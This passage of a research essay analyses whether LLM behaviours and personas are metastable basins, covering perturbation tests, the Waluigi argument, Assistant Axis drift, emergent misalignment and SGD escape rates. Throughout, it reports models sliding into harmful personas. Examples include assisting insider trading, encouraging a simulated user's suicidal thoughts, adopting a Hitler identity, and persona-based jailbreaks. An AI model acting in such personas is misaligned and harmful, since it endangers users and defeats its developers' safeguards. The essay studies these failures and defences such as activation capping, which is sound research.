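A more direct test is to disturb a run once and check whether it returns. In a process with randomness, the disturbed run will not exactly match an undisturbed run from the same start, because two undisturbed runs would not match either. The stochastic floor is how often two undisturbed runs from the same start end differently through sampling alone.

Kaplanski ran such tests on OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini at a temperature of 0.8. In the main experiment, the model continued a text for 30 steps of up to 120 tokens each, and the program kept only the last 12,000 characters. At step 15, the program inserted a passage of 20 to 400 tokens taken from late in another such run. Kaplanski sorted the embeddings into 12 clusters and compared the final cluster of each disturbed run with that of an undisturbed run from the same opening. There were 200 runs for each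 passage length.

Two undisturbed runs ended in different clusters 35 percent of the time. With 20 inserted tokens, 41.5 percent of the runs ended in a different cluster from their twins. The share passed one half at about 40 tokens, or two sentences, and reached 67 percent at 400, which is 32 percentage points above the undisturbed rate. Because that rate is so high, passing one half at 40 tokens doesn't show that the loop is easy to redirect. The figure of 40 is also uncertain. Three ways of estimating it gave 36, 41 and 52, and the 95 percent interval for the estimate of 52 runs from 8.5 to 242, mainly because the experiment used only five kinds of prompt.

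The floor of 35 percent may reflect openings from which chance decides between two endings. If every opening led to one ending with probability 77 percent and to another with probability 23 percent, two runs from the same opening would differ in about 35 percent of cases. The floor could also come from texts near a boundary between k-means clusters, where a slight difference in wording changes the cluster.

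The content of the passage mattered as well as its length. In a smaller pilot, off-topic encyclopedia-style text changed the final cluster in 22 to 26 percent of runs, no more than chance, whether it was 20 or 400 tokens long. In the dialogue loop, such text changed the ending in 70 percent of runs at 20 tokens and 58 percent at 400. Because the rate did not rise with the amount of text, it could be mostly chance, so the chance rate for that loop needs to be measured separately.

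### Does the change last?

A run that ends in a different cluster may have moved there later by chance, rather than because the passage pushed it out of a basin. Kaplanski therefore also counted lasting escapes, in which the run jumps to another cluster at the moment of insertion and is outside its old cluster at the end. In the loop with trimmed memory, the reported share of lasting escapes at 400 tokens is about 36 percent, but the detailed counts give 28 percent. Of the 200 runs, 69 jumped. Of these, 13 returned to their old cluster, 32 stayed in the new one and 24 moved on to a third, which makes 56 lasting escapes. The reported 36 percent cannot be right for this set, because only 34.5 percent of the runs jumped at all.

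Kaplanski then let the program keep the full history and tested longer passages:

| Inserted tokens | Jumped at insertion | Outside old cluster at the end | In the cluster it jumped to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 41% | 31% | 18% |
| 400 | 68% | 53% | 29% |
| 600 | 85% | 69% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 69% | 41% |
| 1,500 | 94% | 79% | 51% |
| 2,000 | 96% | 74% | 32% |
| 3,000 | 96% | 78% | 41% |

The last two columns count only runs that jumped. With full history, the rate of lasting escape passes 50 percent at about 400 tokens and levels off at 75 to 80 percent. Kaplanski concludes that the memory rule determines whether a disturbance lasts, because the trimmed loop deletes the inserted passage within 10 to 15 steps and then drifts back.

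The numbers do not support this explanation well. At 600 characters per step, it takes about 20 steps to push a passage out of a window of 12,000 characters, and only 14 steps followed the insertion. The share of runs that jumped at the insertion should also have been the same in both experiments, because neither program had deleted anything yet. At step 15 the text was about 10,000 characters long, and a passage of 400 tokens adds about 1,600, which keeps it below the limit. Yet 34.5 percent of runs jumped with trimmed memory and 68 percent with full history, presumably because k-means drew different borders in the two data sets. Among the runs that jumped, about four fifths ended outside their old cluster in both experiments. The results for passages of 600 tokens or more cannot be compared, because the experiment with trimmed memory did not include passages that long.

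Memory rules must matter in principle, because a deleted passage can affect later output only through what the model wrote while the passage was visible. To measure that effect, an experiment would have to use the same clusters for both loops and continue the runs until the trimmed loop had deleted the passage.

The results also depend on the observable and the clustering. With trimmed memory and 400 tokens, 16 percent of runs jumped and stayed in the same new cluster. The share rose to 27 percent when Kaplanski embedded only the latest reply. With the original observable, the share was 10 percent when using 4 clusters instead of 12, and 39.5 percent when using a method that sets the number of clusters automatically. The share was below one half in every case, and that conclusion is safer than any single percentage.

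Long inserted passages almost guarantee the jump. A 1,500-token passage has about 6,000 characters, but the embedding covers only the last 4,000, so right after the insertion it reflects only the inserted text.

This also contributed to a dip in the last column of the table, where passages of 2,000 tokens seemed to hold a run in its new cluster less often than passages of 1,500 or 3,000, by about 14 percentage points. The dip need not reflect a complicated arrangement of basins. When Kaplanski waited three steps before recording the new cluster, so that the embedding included some of the model's own writing, the dip shrank by about half. In a separate check, Kaplanski extended the runs from 30 to 80 steps without changing the clusters, and the dip shrank by 73 percent, to about 4 points. The 95 percent interval then ran from a dip of 16 points to a rise of 7, so a real effect remains possible,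 but the data can be explained without one.

### When the inserted text replaces the state

In loops that keep only the latest version of a text, an inserted passage replaces the entire state. When Kaplanski inserted a passage into a paraphrasing loop or a loop that summarised and negated, between 94 and 100 percent of the runs ended in a different cluster. This made the loops appear extremely fragile, but it doesn't show how large a disturbance is needed to push a run from one cluster to another.

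Kaplanski separated the two effects by showing the model the passage for one step while keeping the model's own reply as the next state:

| Loop | Inserted tokens | Passage enters the state | Model only sees the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase, latest version only | 80 | 92% | 32% |
| Paraphrase, latest version only | 200 | 98% | 18% |
| Summarise and negate, latest version only | 80 | 90% | 18% |
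| Summarise and negate, latest version only | 200 | 92% | 12% |
| Continue, growing text | 80 | 54% | 40% |
| Continue, growing text | 200 | 70% | 36% |

The rates for the first two loops fall to between 12 and 32 percent, so most of their apparent fragility came from the program. The difference is smaller in the growing text because the passage is added to the old text instead of replacing it.

Replacing the state can still test whether every starting text leads to one common attractor. If so, the runs would have returned to the cluster of their twins even after a complete replacement, but at least nine in ten did not do so within the remaining 14 steps. These loops therefore either have several long-lived endings or stay near whatever text they receive.

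### Sweeping forward and back

Another test looks for two stable states under the same conditions. The researcher slowly changes a setting in one direction, then changes it back, and checks whether the system retraces its path. If its state at a given setting depends on the direction of change, the system shows hysteresis.

In the double well, one can tilt the ground by adding a constant push h:

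dq/dt = q − q³ + h.

A ball starts in the left-hand valley with h at −0.6, and h slowly rises. The ball stays there until the valley disappears at h = 0.385, then rolls to the right-hand valley. When h falls again, the ball stays on the right until h reaches −0.385. At h = 0, the ball is at −1 when h is rising and at 1 when h is falling. Between −0.385 and 0.385 both valleys exist, and which one the ball occupies depends on its history.

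A system with a single stable state can produce a similar loop if it responds slowly. Suppose each step closes a tenth of the distance between x and a target h. If h rises by 0.01 per step, x stays about 0.1 below it. When h falls at the same rate, x stays about 0.1 above it, so the two paths are about 0.2 apart at the same value of h. Making the sweep ten times slower reduces this gap to about 0.02, whereas two separate valleys would remain two units apart at h = 0.

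*Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) shows hysteresis caused by delay. The researchers gave agents a stored emotional state and measured the area between its decline and its recovery. The area was zero without a stored state, 4.36 with simple persistence and 21.19 with strong built-in inertia. This area measures the delay that the designers added and does not require two stable states.

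With noise, a sweep can also be too slow. If the researcher waits at each setting for longer than the residence time, the ball crosses the hill in both directions and the loop closes. A loop that persists at moderate speeds and closes at very slow ones is therefore a sign of metastability. To show the loop, the wait at each setting has to be longer than the settling time and shorter than the residence time. In the noisy double well at D = 0.05, the ball settles in about half a time unit and stays in one well for about 660, so ten units at each setting would be enough while h is near zero.

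The two paths must also differ only in their order. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) reports that models trained along two paths to the same final setting ended with different abilities. But one path had 400 training steps and the other had 200, so the extra training could explain the difference.

### A language switch that outlasted its cause

A past disturbance can continue to affect a language model's output through the text alone, as Liu (2026) shows in *Leverage Is Not Reach*. Liu made Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answer English questions in Chinese by strengthening the output of one neuron. When the intervention stopped partway through a reply, between 83 and 100 percent of the replies continued in Chinese.

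Liu tested whether the intervention had flipped an internal switch with two stable positions. Without changing the neuron, Liu gave the model replies that already began in Chinese. The model continued in Chinese on 11 of 12 prompts, but used Chinese on none when the replies had an ordinary opening. The Chinese text was therefore enough to keep the reply in Chinese, so a lasting change in the neuron isn't needed to explain why it stayed in Chinese.

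Liu concludes that the persistence is momentum in the context, not bistability. This is right for the neuron, but if the state is the whole context, Chinese and English replies could still be two long-lived sets of states under the same update rule. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) gives an extreme example, a toy rule under which a text repeats its first digit, 0 or 1, forever. There, too, the text alone preserves the outcome. Twelve prompts and short replies cannot show how long a real model would stay in either language.

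Liu also found that the switch took longer when the intervention was weaker. It appeared with the first token at high strength, but only after 96 tokens near the weakest strength that still worked. Liu interprets this delay as a sign of a gradual transition without hysteresis. But the delay does not rule out hysteresis, because the tilted double well has both. When h is just above 0.385, the edge of its hysteresis loop, the ball stays for a long time near where the valley used to be.

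### From "often ends here" to a residence time

A hypothetical example shows how the tests fit together. A model continues a travel story one paragraph at a time, and the program keeps only the last four paragraphs as context. Many stories end up at sea. The researcher counts a story as at sea once at least three of the four paragraphs are set there, and as having left only once none of them is, so a single paragraph ashore doesn't count as leaving.

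First, the researcher generates 200 stories from 40 openings, none of which mentions the sea. After 60 paragraphs, 130 of the stories are set at sea. This justifies saying that stories from a range of openings often end there, but it does not show how long they stay. The same 65 percent would result if, with each new paragraph, 3.7 percent of the stories on land moved to sea and 2 percent of those at sea moved to land, or if both rates were ten times as high. The mean stay at sea would be 50 paragraphs in the first case and five in the second.

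Next, the researcher takes 100 stories at sea and replaces two of the four paragraphs in each with scenes from stories set on land. Ten steps later, 78 are at sea, compared with 82 of 100 undisturbed stories. This four-point difference could easily be chance, although the data are also consistent with a true difference of up to 15 points. The disturbed stories typically took about five steps to return. By the tenth step, the program has deleted both the original sea paragraphs and the replacements, so the model must have carried the setting forward in its own writing. When the researcher replaces all four paragraphs, only 30 of 100 stories are at sea after ten steps. The set therefore attracts stories that have been partly moved away from it, but it does not quickly draw in every story.

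Finally, the researcher follows 200 stories, each from the time it has settled at sea until it leaves or 150 steps have passed. The table compares the number still at sea with two predictions. In the first, every story has a 2 percent chance of leaving at each step. In the second, half the stories have a 4 percent chance of leaving at each step and the other half have a 0.5 percent chance.

| Steps | Observed | One rate | Two rates |
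|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 118 | 121 | 124 |
| 50 | 75 | 73 | 91 |
| 100 | 25 | 27 | 62 |
| 150 | 11 | 10 | 47 |

The data fit both predictions after 25 steps, but only the single-rate prediction after 100. If the second prediction had been right, the label "at sea" would probably have covered two different kinds of story, and the researcher would have had to separate them before reporting a residence time.

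At this temperature and with this four-paragraph window, the sea is a metastable state with a mean residence time of about 50 paragraphs, ten times the settling time. It is not an attractor, because undisturbed stories leave it. The researcher would have to repeat the last experiment at several temperatures to find out whether sampling noise makes them leave.

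## Personas and aligned conduct as basins

Developers train chat models to express a helpful, honest and harmless persona by default. If this conduct is only metastable, a long enough conversation will end it. In a 2023 post, *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, Nardo made the stronger claim that conversations eventually reach a bad character and stay there. A comment on the post contains a toy case simple enough to check this claim exactly.

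### The Waluigi argument

The argument treats a language model as a simulator of characters. The training text contains many kinds of character, so the model's prediction for the next line is a weighted mixture of what each plausible character would write. Each new line changes the characters' weights roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes. Characters who were more likely to write that line gain weight, and the others lose it.

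Suppose a prompt says that Bob hates croissants and loves a full English breakfast. Bob may be sincere, but a reader of dystopian novels might suspect that he secretly loves croissants and is hiding it from the police. Nardo calls the sincere character a luigi and the pretender a waluigi, after two rivals in Nintendo's video games.

Nardo argues that describing a good character makes its opposite more likely, partly because rules tend to appear in texts where someone breaks them. If a forum bans talk of pink elephants, its users have probably been talking about them. Reversing a character's traits also takes very little information compared with specifying them. And stories often pair a protagonist with an antagonist who has the opposite traits.

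The rest of the argument goes as follows:

1. The mixture contains a good character and a bad one who pretends to be good.
2. The bad character sometimes writes a line that the good one never would, so at every step the model has some chance of writing such a line.
3. One such line permanently reduces the good character's weight to zero.
4. No line does the same to the bad character, because a pretender can write anything that the good character can.
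5. The mixture can therefore collapse in only one direction, and a long enough conversation ends with the bad character.

Nardo tentatively conjectured that the bad characters are "attractor states" of the model. The evidence came from Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, which sometimes turned rude or hostile. Nardo had seen no transcript in which it became polite again. But people had collected these transcripts as examples of bad behaviour, and any that ended soon after the change can't show how long it would have lasted.

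The conjecture that every conversation should end with a bad persona differs from the Waluigi effect, which is that training a model to have some property makes it easier to elicit the opposite property. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) models the effect formally, with several component personas that combine into the model's output and change when the whole is constrained. This account could explain why a bad persona is available, but not why every conversation should end with it.

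### Good behaviour as evidence

The argument assumes that if there is a small chance of a bad line at every step, one is certain to appear eventually. A commenter objected that each good line is also evidence for the good character, so the chance of a bad line keeps falling.

In the toy case, the good character always writes A, the bad character writes A or B with equal probability, and each character has a prior probability of one half. Each A doubles the odds in favour of the good character, because the good character is twice as likely as the bad one to write it. After ten As, the probability of the good character is 1024/1025, and the probability that the next symbol is B is 1/2050.

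Even in an endless run, the probability that B ever appears is only one half, because the good character never produces B and the bad one eventually does. Similarly, a repetition loop whose exit probabilities have a finite sum can have a positive probability of never ending. More generally, if the good character never writes a bad line and the predictor conditions on the whole conversation, the probability that the conversation ever turns bad is at most the bad character's prior probability.

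Nardo accepted that the mathematics was probably right, but replied that training has eliminated pretenders who misbehave half the time, and that those remaining behave perfectly until they meet a particular phrase, different for each pretender. Good behaviour is then no evidence against them. Even so, the upper limit still holds. A conversation now turns bad only if someone writes the right phrase, so the cause is an outside input rather than random sampling that gradually weakens the good persona.

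Another commenter questioned whether a model's predictions include a character who behaves well forever. Suppose the good character also writes B, but only one time in a hundred. Every endless run then contains a B, as the argument requires, but a B no longer rules out the good character. After ten As and one B, the good character still has a probability of about 95 percent. So with perfect memory, a B is certain to appear only if the good character can also write one, and then a single B doesn't settle which character is writing.

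### What a limited memory changes

Several commenters defended the original argument by pointing out that a language model has a finite context window. If the predictor in the toy case sees only the last ten symbols, the evidence for the good character stops accumulating after ten As, so a B is certain to appear eventually.

The bad character is not permanent either. While the window contains only As, the chance of a B is 1/2050 per step, so the all-A state lasts 2,050 steps on average. Once a B appears, it rules out the good character, and the predictor outputs A or B with equal probability until ten As in a row push the last B out of the window.

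To write k As in a row, the predictor must first write k − 1 in a row and then one more symbol, which is a B half of the time and forces it to start again. The average wait w(k) therefore satisfies

w(k) = 2w(k − 1) + 2, with w(0) = 0.

This gives 2, 6, 14 and so on, up to 2,046 for k = 10. That is the average time until the window again contains only As and the good character is back at 1024/1025.

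Each character therefore lasts about 2,000 steps, while the window's contents turn over every ten steps. Both characters are metastable rather than absorbing, and in the long run the predictor spends half its time with each.

One commenter changed the bad character so that it writes B forever after its first B. The bad state is then absorbing, and the original conclusion holds. But this assumption conflicts with Nardo's account of Sydney, in which polite people are always polite, while rude people are sometimes rude and sometimes polite. If the context window is finite, a rude character who is sometimes polite will eventually be polite for long enough that no rudeness remains in the window.

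Temperature also affects the two characters differently. In the good character's all-A state, the logit gap between A and B is ln 2049, or about 7.6. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares the odds against a B, so the state lasts about 4.2 million steps instead of 2,050. In the bad character's state, A and B are equally likely at any temperature. That state lasts because returning to the good character takes ten As in a row, which still takes 2,046 steps on average. At T = 0.5, the predictor is therefore in the good character's state more than 99.9 percent of the time, the opposite of what the argument implies.

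Nardo's asymmetry still appears in how the two states respond to disturbances. Inserting a single B into the all-A window switches the predictor at once, while switching it back can take ten inserted As. At T = 1 the two states last almost equally long when left alone, but the good one is much easier to disturb.

Forgetting is also too slow to explain a chatbot that turns hostile within minutes. For a window of K symbols, the two average times are 2ᴷ⁺¹ + 2 and 2ᴷ⁺¹ − 2 steps, or about two billion each for K = 30. One commenter likewise recalled that bad characters seemed to emerge sooner than one would expect from the size of GPT-3's window. If a conversation ends before the window is full, the program has deleted nothing, and the result for unlimited memory applies.

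Nardo withdrew part of the claim in the same discussion, writing that "attractor" might be the wrong technical word. Nardo meant that the good character's weight grows slowly and can fall again, while the bad character's weight can jump to 100 percent with a single token and stay there. Nardo also conceded that the change is not inevitable. The bad characters are only "approximately-absorbing classes", or metastable states, and a conversation may fall into another such state first, such as endless repetition of one word.

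### Measuring drift away from the assistant

In the toy case we know the weight of each character exactly. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a comparable quantity inside three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They told each model to answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost. For each role, they averaged the activations in a middle layer over the model's replies. They subtracted the average over all the roles from the average for the model's ordinary replies. The resulting direction is the Assistant Axis, and a reply's position along it indicates how close the model is to its default persona.

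The axis lies close to the direction along which the roles differ most, with consultants and reviewers near the assistant end and ghosts and bards near the other. The axis also affects behaviour. When the researchers told Qwen to act as an economist, it identified itself as a language model. When they also pushed its activations away from the assistant end, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

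A model's position on the axis is still only an observable, and it doesn't fully determine how the model behaves. Angel and demon personas lie about equally far from the assistant persona, but a model playing a demon gives more harmful answers.

To study drift, Lu and colleagues had another model play the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas. The models stayed in the assistant's range when they helped with coding or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. This happened in all three models, with each of three models playing the user. In one conversation, Llama ended up encouraging a simulated user's suicidal thoughts.

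This kind of drift may or may not be an escape from a metastable state. The published curves average many conversations, and an average can fall smoothly even if each conversation stays near the assistant persona for a while and then jumps away at a random time. It can also fall smoothly because users' messages gradually change.

Another result favours the second explanation. Lu and colleagues used embeddings of 15,000 user messages to predict the position of the reply that followed each one. The embeddings accounted for 53 to 77 percent of the variation in position, but only 10 percent of the variation in the change from the previous reply. They conclude that the position depends mainly on the latest message, not on the model's previous position. If so, the model behaves more like a system driven by its input than like one held in a basin.

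These figures do not measure inertia directly. A message about a traumatic experience also indicates that the conversation resembles therapy, so it carries information about earlier messages. The low figure for the change is also hard to interpret, because the latest message would predict the change poorly even if every reply depended only on that message. The change also depends on the message before it. A better test would predict the position from both the latest message and the previous position. The past would matter if two conversations received the same message but stayed apart because they had started apart.

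Earlier turns did matter in another of their experiments. They gave Qwen a role and an unrelated question, then asked one of 440 harmful questions. The further the first reply was from the assistant persona, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. But the role instructions were still in the context, so the model may have been responding to them.

### Does the assistant persona pull conversations back?

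Lu and colleagues also describe a conversation that they take to show an "Assistant attractor". The first message told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading. Qwen's position dropped far from the assistant's range, and fell further when the user asked about the broker's background. It rose when the user asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research. Enough of these requests brought it back into the assistant's range. Qwen had answered all the earlier unethical requests, but it now refused to help with a fake passport in half of the repeated runs.

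Qwen's position did return towards the assistant, but the user's requests may have caused this. Ordinary requests for explanations keep the position near the assistant in any conversation, so a model that responded only to its latest message would have returned too. A return after messages that favour neither persona would be evidence for an attractor. The recovery was also incomplete. Without a jailbreak, the three models had given harmful answers to only 0.5 to 4.5 percent of a different set of harmful questions. Qwen's position had returned, but its context still contained the broker's instructions and earlier answers.

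A model can also revert from a persona assigned by a prompt to its default one. Ko and Geiping cite a study in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly from its assigned persona within eight rounds of self-play. According to Lu and colleagues, that study attributes the drift to the model's attention to the initial instructions weakening as the conversation grows. This would cause drift without any random escape over a barrier.

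In an example from *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026), an agent with the persona of "Paul" responded to an ordinary greeting by treating Paul as someone else. It also denied that it could communicate through Discord, the chat service it was using. After the user contradicted it, it answered as Paul again. The paper sensibly tests separately whether the model has really resumed the persona after such a recovery, since a reply in the right voice is only observable behavior and could occur even if it hasn't.

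A model can also be kept near the assistant by force. Lu and colleagues did this with activation capping, which sets a minimum position τ. If v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length one, and h is the list of activations, the rule is

h → h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0).

If the position h·v is 2 and τ is 5, the rule adds 3v and moves the position to 5. If the position is already above 5, the rule changes nothing. Capping several layers in this way reduced harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60 percent without lowering performance on four tests of ability. This shows that the position influences behaviour, but not that the uncapped model has a basin, because capping changes the update rule by adding a lower limit on the position.

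### The case for a second, harmful basin

Beckmann and Butlin (2026) argue in *Where is the Mind?* that the space of personas has several basins of attraction. They are philosophers asking which parts of a language model, if any, might count as minds, and distinct personas would be easier to count if there were natural boundaries between them. They call a region a basin if it is privileged, meaning the model tends to converge on it, and sticky, meaning the model resists leaving it. They are most confident that the assistant is a basin, and they propose two other candidates, an "evil" persona and one they call Aura, which claims to be conscious.

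They consider the assistant persona sticky because the model leaves it only under pressure from the conversation. But a system with a single state that follows its input would also behave this way. For example, the earlier system that halves its state and adds an input stays at the same value until the input changes, although it has only one basin.

The evidence that the evil persona is privileged comes mainly from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated areas. Different harmful data sets change the model in similar directions. This evidence is about the effects of training, so it doesn't establish that conversations lead to the same persona. It is also contested. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites a study in which harmful fine-tuning and a prompt to act evil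 produced different patterns of harmful answers, which is hard to explain if both simply switch the model to the same persona.

As evidence of stickiness, Beckmann and Butlin cite a study by Ududec and others, which they say found that a model is hard to steer back once it has entered the evil region during a conversation. In that study, *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim, Ududec and colleagues led models into a harmful persona through context alone. But the persona they found hard to reverse was one they had trained into GPT-4.1 by fine-tuning.

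For that test, they fine-tuned the model on 90 harmless biographical facts about Hitler, written in the first person. They then filled the context with answers typical of an ordinary AI assistant, such as that it does not wear glasses because it has no physical form. After two passes through the training data, these answers recovered 68 percent of the lost alignment score. After five passes, they recovered only 14 percent. More training made the persona harder to reverse through the context, but this does not show that a persona adopted during a conversation is hard to leave.

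Other interventions reverse harmful fine-tuning more easily. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that further fine-tuning on a small amount of benign data can undo it. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues brought rates of misaligned behavior back to nearly normal by adjusting individual internal features.

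The personas that Berczi and colleagues produced through the context may also be too superficial to count as basins. A reader who tried to replicate the experiment found that Llama often said it seemed to be looking at someone's profile. The researchers replied that they had seen this too, and that persona induction through the context is largely role-play. Beckmann and Butlin distinguish such superficial roles from the deeper personas they associate with basins.

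### Sudden switches without two stable states

A sudden change of persona looks like a ball crossing a hill, but ordinary Bayesian updating can produce one as well. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, describe a model's behaviour as a belief about which of two concepts applies, for example a psychopathic persona or its absence. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the strength of the evidence. In logarithms the multiplication becomes an addition:

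log-odds = b + γN¹⁻ᵅ + am.

Here b is the logarithm of the prior odds, and N is the number of examples of the persona in the context. The constant γ sets how much the examples count, and α allows later examples to count less than earlier ones. The last term covers activation steering, where m is the strength of a push on the model's activations and a measures its effect. The probability of the persona is 1/(1 + exp(−log-odds)).

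Suppose b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0, without steering. The persona's probability is 5 percent after three examples, 50 percent after six and 95 percent after nine. The log-odds rise by the same amount with every example, and only the conversion into a probability makes the change look sudden. Steering that adds 2 to the log-odds moves the crossover from six examples to four. Each combination of examples and steering gives exactly one probability, so the system has no second stable state.

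Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama-3.1-8B with five personas, including psychopathy and moral nihilism. The model saw up to 128 examples answered in the persona's manner, then answered whether it would say a given statement. They fitted the formula at some steering strengths and predicted the results at others. The correlation between predicted and measured probabilities was 0.98, and the formula also predicted the crossover points well.

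This is strong evidence that updating can account for sudden switches, but it does not rule out basins. The examples in these experiments always pointed towards the target persona. A ball in the tilted double well also switches once as the tilt grows, and the second stable state becomes visible only when the tilt is reversed. The formula describes averages better than individual results, and many abrupt jumps at different points can average to a smooth curve. Bigelow and colleagues considered only two concepts at a time, in models with at most 9 billion parameters.

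The in-context experiments of Berczi and colleagues extend the result to larger models. Llama 3.3 70B identified as Hitler half the time after about six of the biographical facts, and the rate rose along the curve the belief model predicts. On five unrelated questions, its alignment score fell from about 92 to 53 out of 100, although on a broader set of 38 questions it fell only from 91 to 74. Lists of facts about German cities or Israeli dishes caused no such change, even with 90 examples. This fits the updating account, since no well-known character would explain such lists.

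One of their results is hard to describe in terms of basins. They filled a context with equal numbers of tagged facts from the harmful persona and untagged ordinary assistant answers. The model nearly always answered as the harmful persona when the next question had tags, and stayed close to the assistant when it didn't. The format of the next question therefore selected between the personas, so a conversation like this isn't in either one's basin before the question arrives.

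### Telling a basin from updating

The two explanations overlap because a model's own replies become part of its context. In the toy case with a ten-symbol memory, the predictor only updates on what it has written, and this produces two metastable states. Experiments need to test whether a model's own replies pull it back towards a persona more strongly than the evidence in the context justifies.

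If a predictor updates exactly, remembers everything and samples from its own probabilities at T = 1, its replies will raise the probability of a persona in some runs and lower it in others, but the average over all runs will stay the same. In the toy case with unlimited memory, the good character starts with a probability of one half, and half of the runs end with each character.

A researcher could therefore prepare contexts in which a model expresses a second persona 20 percent or 80 percent of the time. The model would then continue each conversation many times, with user messages that favour neither persona. The three explanations predict different shares of runs in the second persona after several turns:

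| Explanation | Start at 20 percent | Start at 80 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Exact updating, full memory | Still about 20 percent | Still about 80 percent |
| Updating, but the early evidence fades | Falls towards the default | Falls towards the default |
| Two basins with a boundary near 50 percent | Falls towards 0 | Rises towards 100 percent |

The temperature has to be 1, because a lower temperature favours whichever persona is already more likely, which makes it look as if there are two basins. The messages also need checking, because seemingly neutral text may favour one persona. Berczi and colleagues found that, early in fine-tuning, the first four to eight assistant answers made the harmful persona more likely. They suspect that the question-and-answer format resembled the training data enough to outweigh the content.

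Another test is to change the order of the evidence. If the model updates exactly, ten facts for a persona followed by ten against it should have the same effect as the reverse order. If recent text counts more, the later facts should outweigh the earlier ones. If the first ten facts move the model into a basin, they can outweigh the later ones, which is a form of hysteresis. Berczi and colleagues found that evidence for the assistant slows the switch to the harmful persona, but they do not report comparing the two orders.

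Beckmann and Butlin showed that one can also disturb a persona without changing the text. They gave Qwen a conversation in which it had claimed to be conscious, then altered the cached results for its earlier replies by about 15 percent in the direction of the assistant. When asked who it was, Qwen called itself a "ghost in the machine" in all ten trials with the original cache and a language model in all ten with the altered cache. The persona therefore depends partly on the cached results. Continuing the altered conversation for many turns would show whether the old persona returns.

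For now, the better-supported explanation of how personas change during a conversation is that the model updates on the conversation. This explanation predicts the crossover points and fits the strong influence of the latest message and the effect of the tags. The studies of drift show that good conduct can deteriorate during a conversation, but none measured a residence time under constant conditions, which a claim of metastability would require.

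## Basins in the weights: stability under further training

A conversation doesn't change a model's weights, so a persona that lasts for thousands of replies may still disappear after a few steps of further training. During training, the weights are the state, and a behaviour corresponds to the set of all weight values that produce it. The behaviour is stable if training steps keep the weights in this set, or if the weights return to it after being pushed out.

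Whether the weights stay in a basin during further training depends on the training data, because the data determine the loss landscape. A claim that a behaviour is stable has to specify the data, the step size and the batch size.

### Gradient descent with noise

Stochastic gradient descent is gradient descent with slopes estimated from random batches of B examples. If ξ is the error in the estimate, the update rule is

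θ → θ − η∇L(θ) + ηξ.

This resembles the noisy ball in the double well, with the loss as the height of the ground. Larger batches make the error smaller, and smaller steps average it over more batches, so the noise intensity is proportional to η/B. If the noise were the same everywhere, Kramers' formula would apply, and the time to leave a minimum would grow exponentially with BΔL/η, where ΔL is the barrier height.

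But the noise depends on direction and position. Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020), in *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics*, argue that near a minimum it is strongest in the directions in which the loss curves most. They derive a noise covariance of about H/B, where H is the Hessian, the table of the loss's curvatures. In a small trained network that recognised handwritten digits, the entries of the two tables had a correlation of up to 0.999. The mean escape time is then

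τ = (2π/|h₂|) · exp[(2BΔL/η) · (s/h₁ + (1 − s)/|h₂|)].

Here h₁ and h₂ are the curvatures along the escape route at the minimum and at the pass, and s is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the route. The escape time still grows exponentially with the barrier height, but the exponent now also depends on the curvature at the minimum. Suppose 2BΔL/η is 20, s is one half and |h₂| is 1. Doubling h₁ from 1 to 2 lowers the exponent from 20 to 15, so the weights leave the sharper minimum about 148 times as fast. With constant noise in one dimension, the same change would speed up escape by a factor of only 1.4. This could explain why stochastic gradient descent tends to end in flat minima.

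Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021), in *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, reach a different formula because they also let the noise depend on the loss. They study the mean-square loss, where each example's contribution to the slope is proportional to the model's error on it. As the errors shrink, so does the noise. If the model fits every example exactly, every batch gives a slope of zero and the weights can never leave. Mori and colleagues approximate the noise covariance by 2L(θ)H/B. Counting time in proportion to the loss makes the noise constant and replaces the landscape L by log L. The escape rate becomes

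κ ≈ (√(h₁|h₂|)/2π) · (L₂/L₁)^−(B/(ηh₁) + 1 − n/2),

where L₁ and L₂ are the losses at the minimum and at the pass, and n is the number of steep directions at the minimum. This is a power law in the ratio of the two losses.

Suppose that B/(ηh₁) is 10 and n is 2, so the power is 10. If the loss is 0.1 at the minimum and 0.2 at the pass, the ratio is 2 and the waiting time is proportional to 2¹⁰, or about 1,000. If the losses are 1 and 1.1, the barrier has the same height, but the waiting time is proportional to 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. With equal curvatures, the formula of Xie and colleagues gives the same waiting time in both cases. Under the power law, having more steep directions also makes escape easier, and with 22 or more, the weights would not stay near this minimum.

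Both groups tested their formulas on tiny networks. Xie and colleagues simulated 100 escapes per setting in networks ten units wide and found the predicted exponential dependence on batch size, step size and sharpness. Mori and colleagues trained a network with ten hidden units to tell odd digits from even ones, then measured how long the loss took to exceed a threshold. The times followed the predicted power law with n set to 9, which they chose to fit the data after estimating n at about 10. But a loss above a threshold does not show that the weights have crossed a pass. *Dynamic of Stochastic Gradient Descent with State-Dependent Noise* (2020) found that, in a two-dimensional model, noise growing with the loss reproduced how often stochastic gradient descent escaped, while constant noise did not.

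Other researchers have proposed that the noise has heavy tails, so that most escapes happen through single large jumps. Xie and colleagues reply that the heavy tails appear when one pools the noise across different weights. They found that the noise looked approximately normal across batches.

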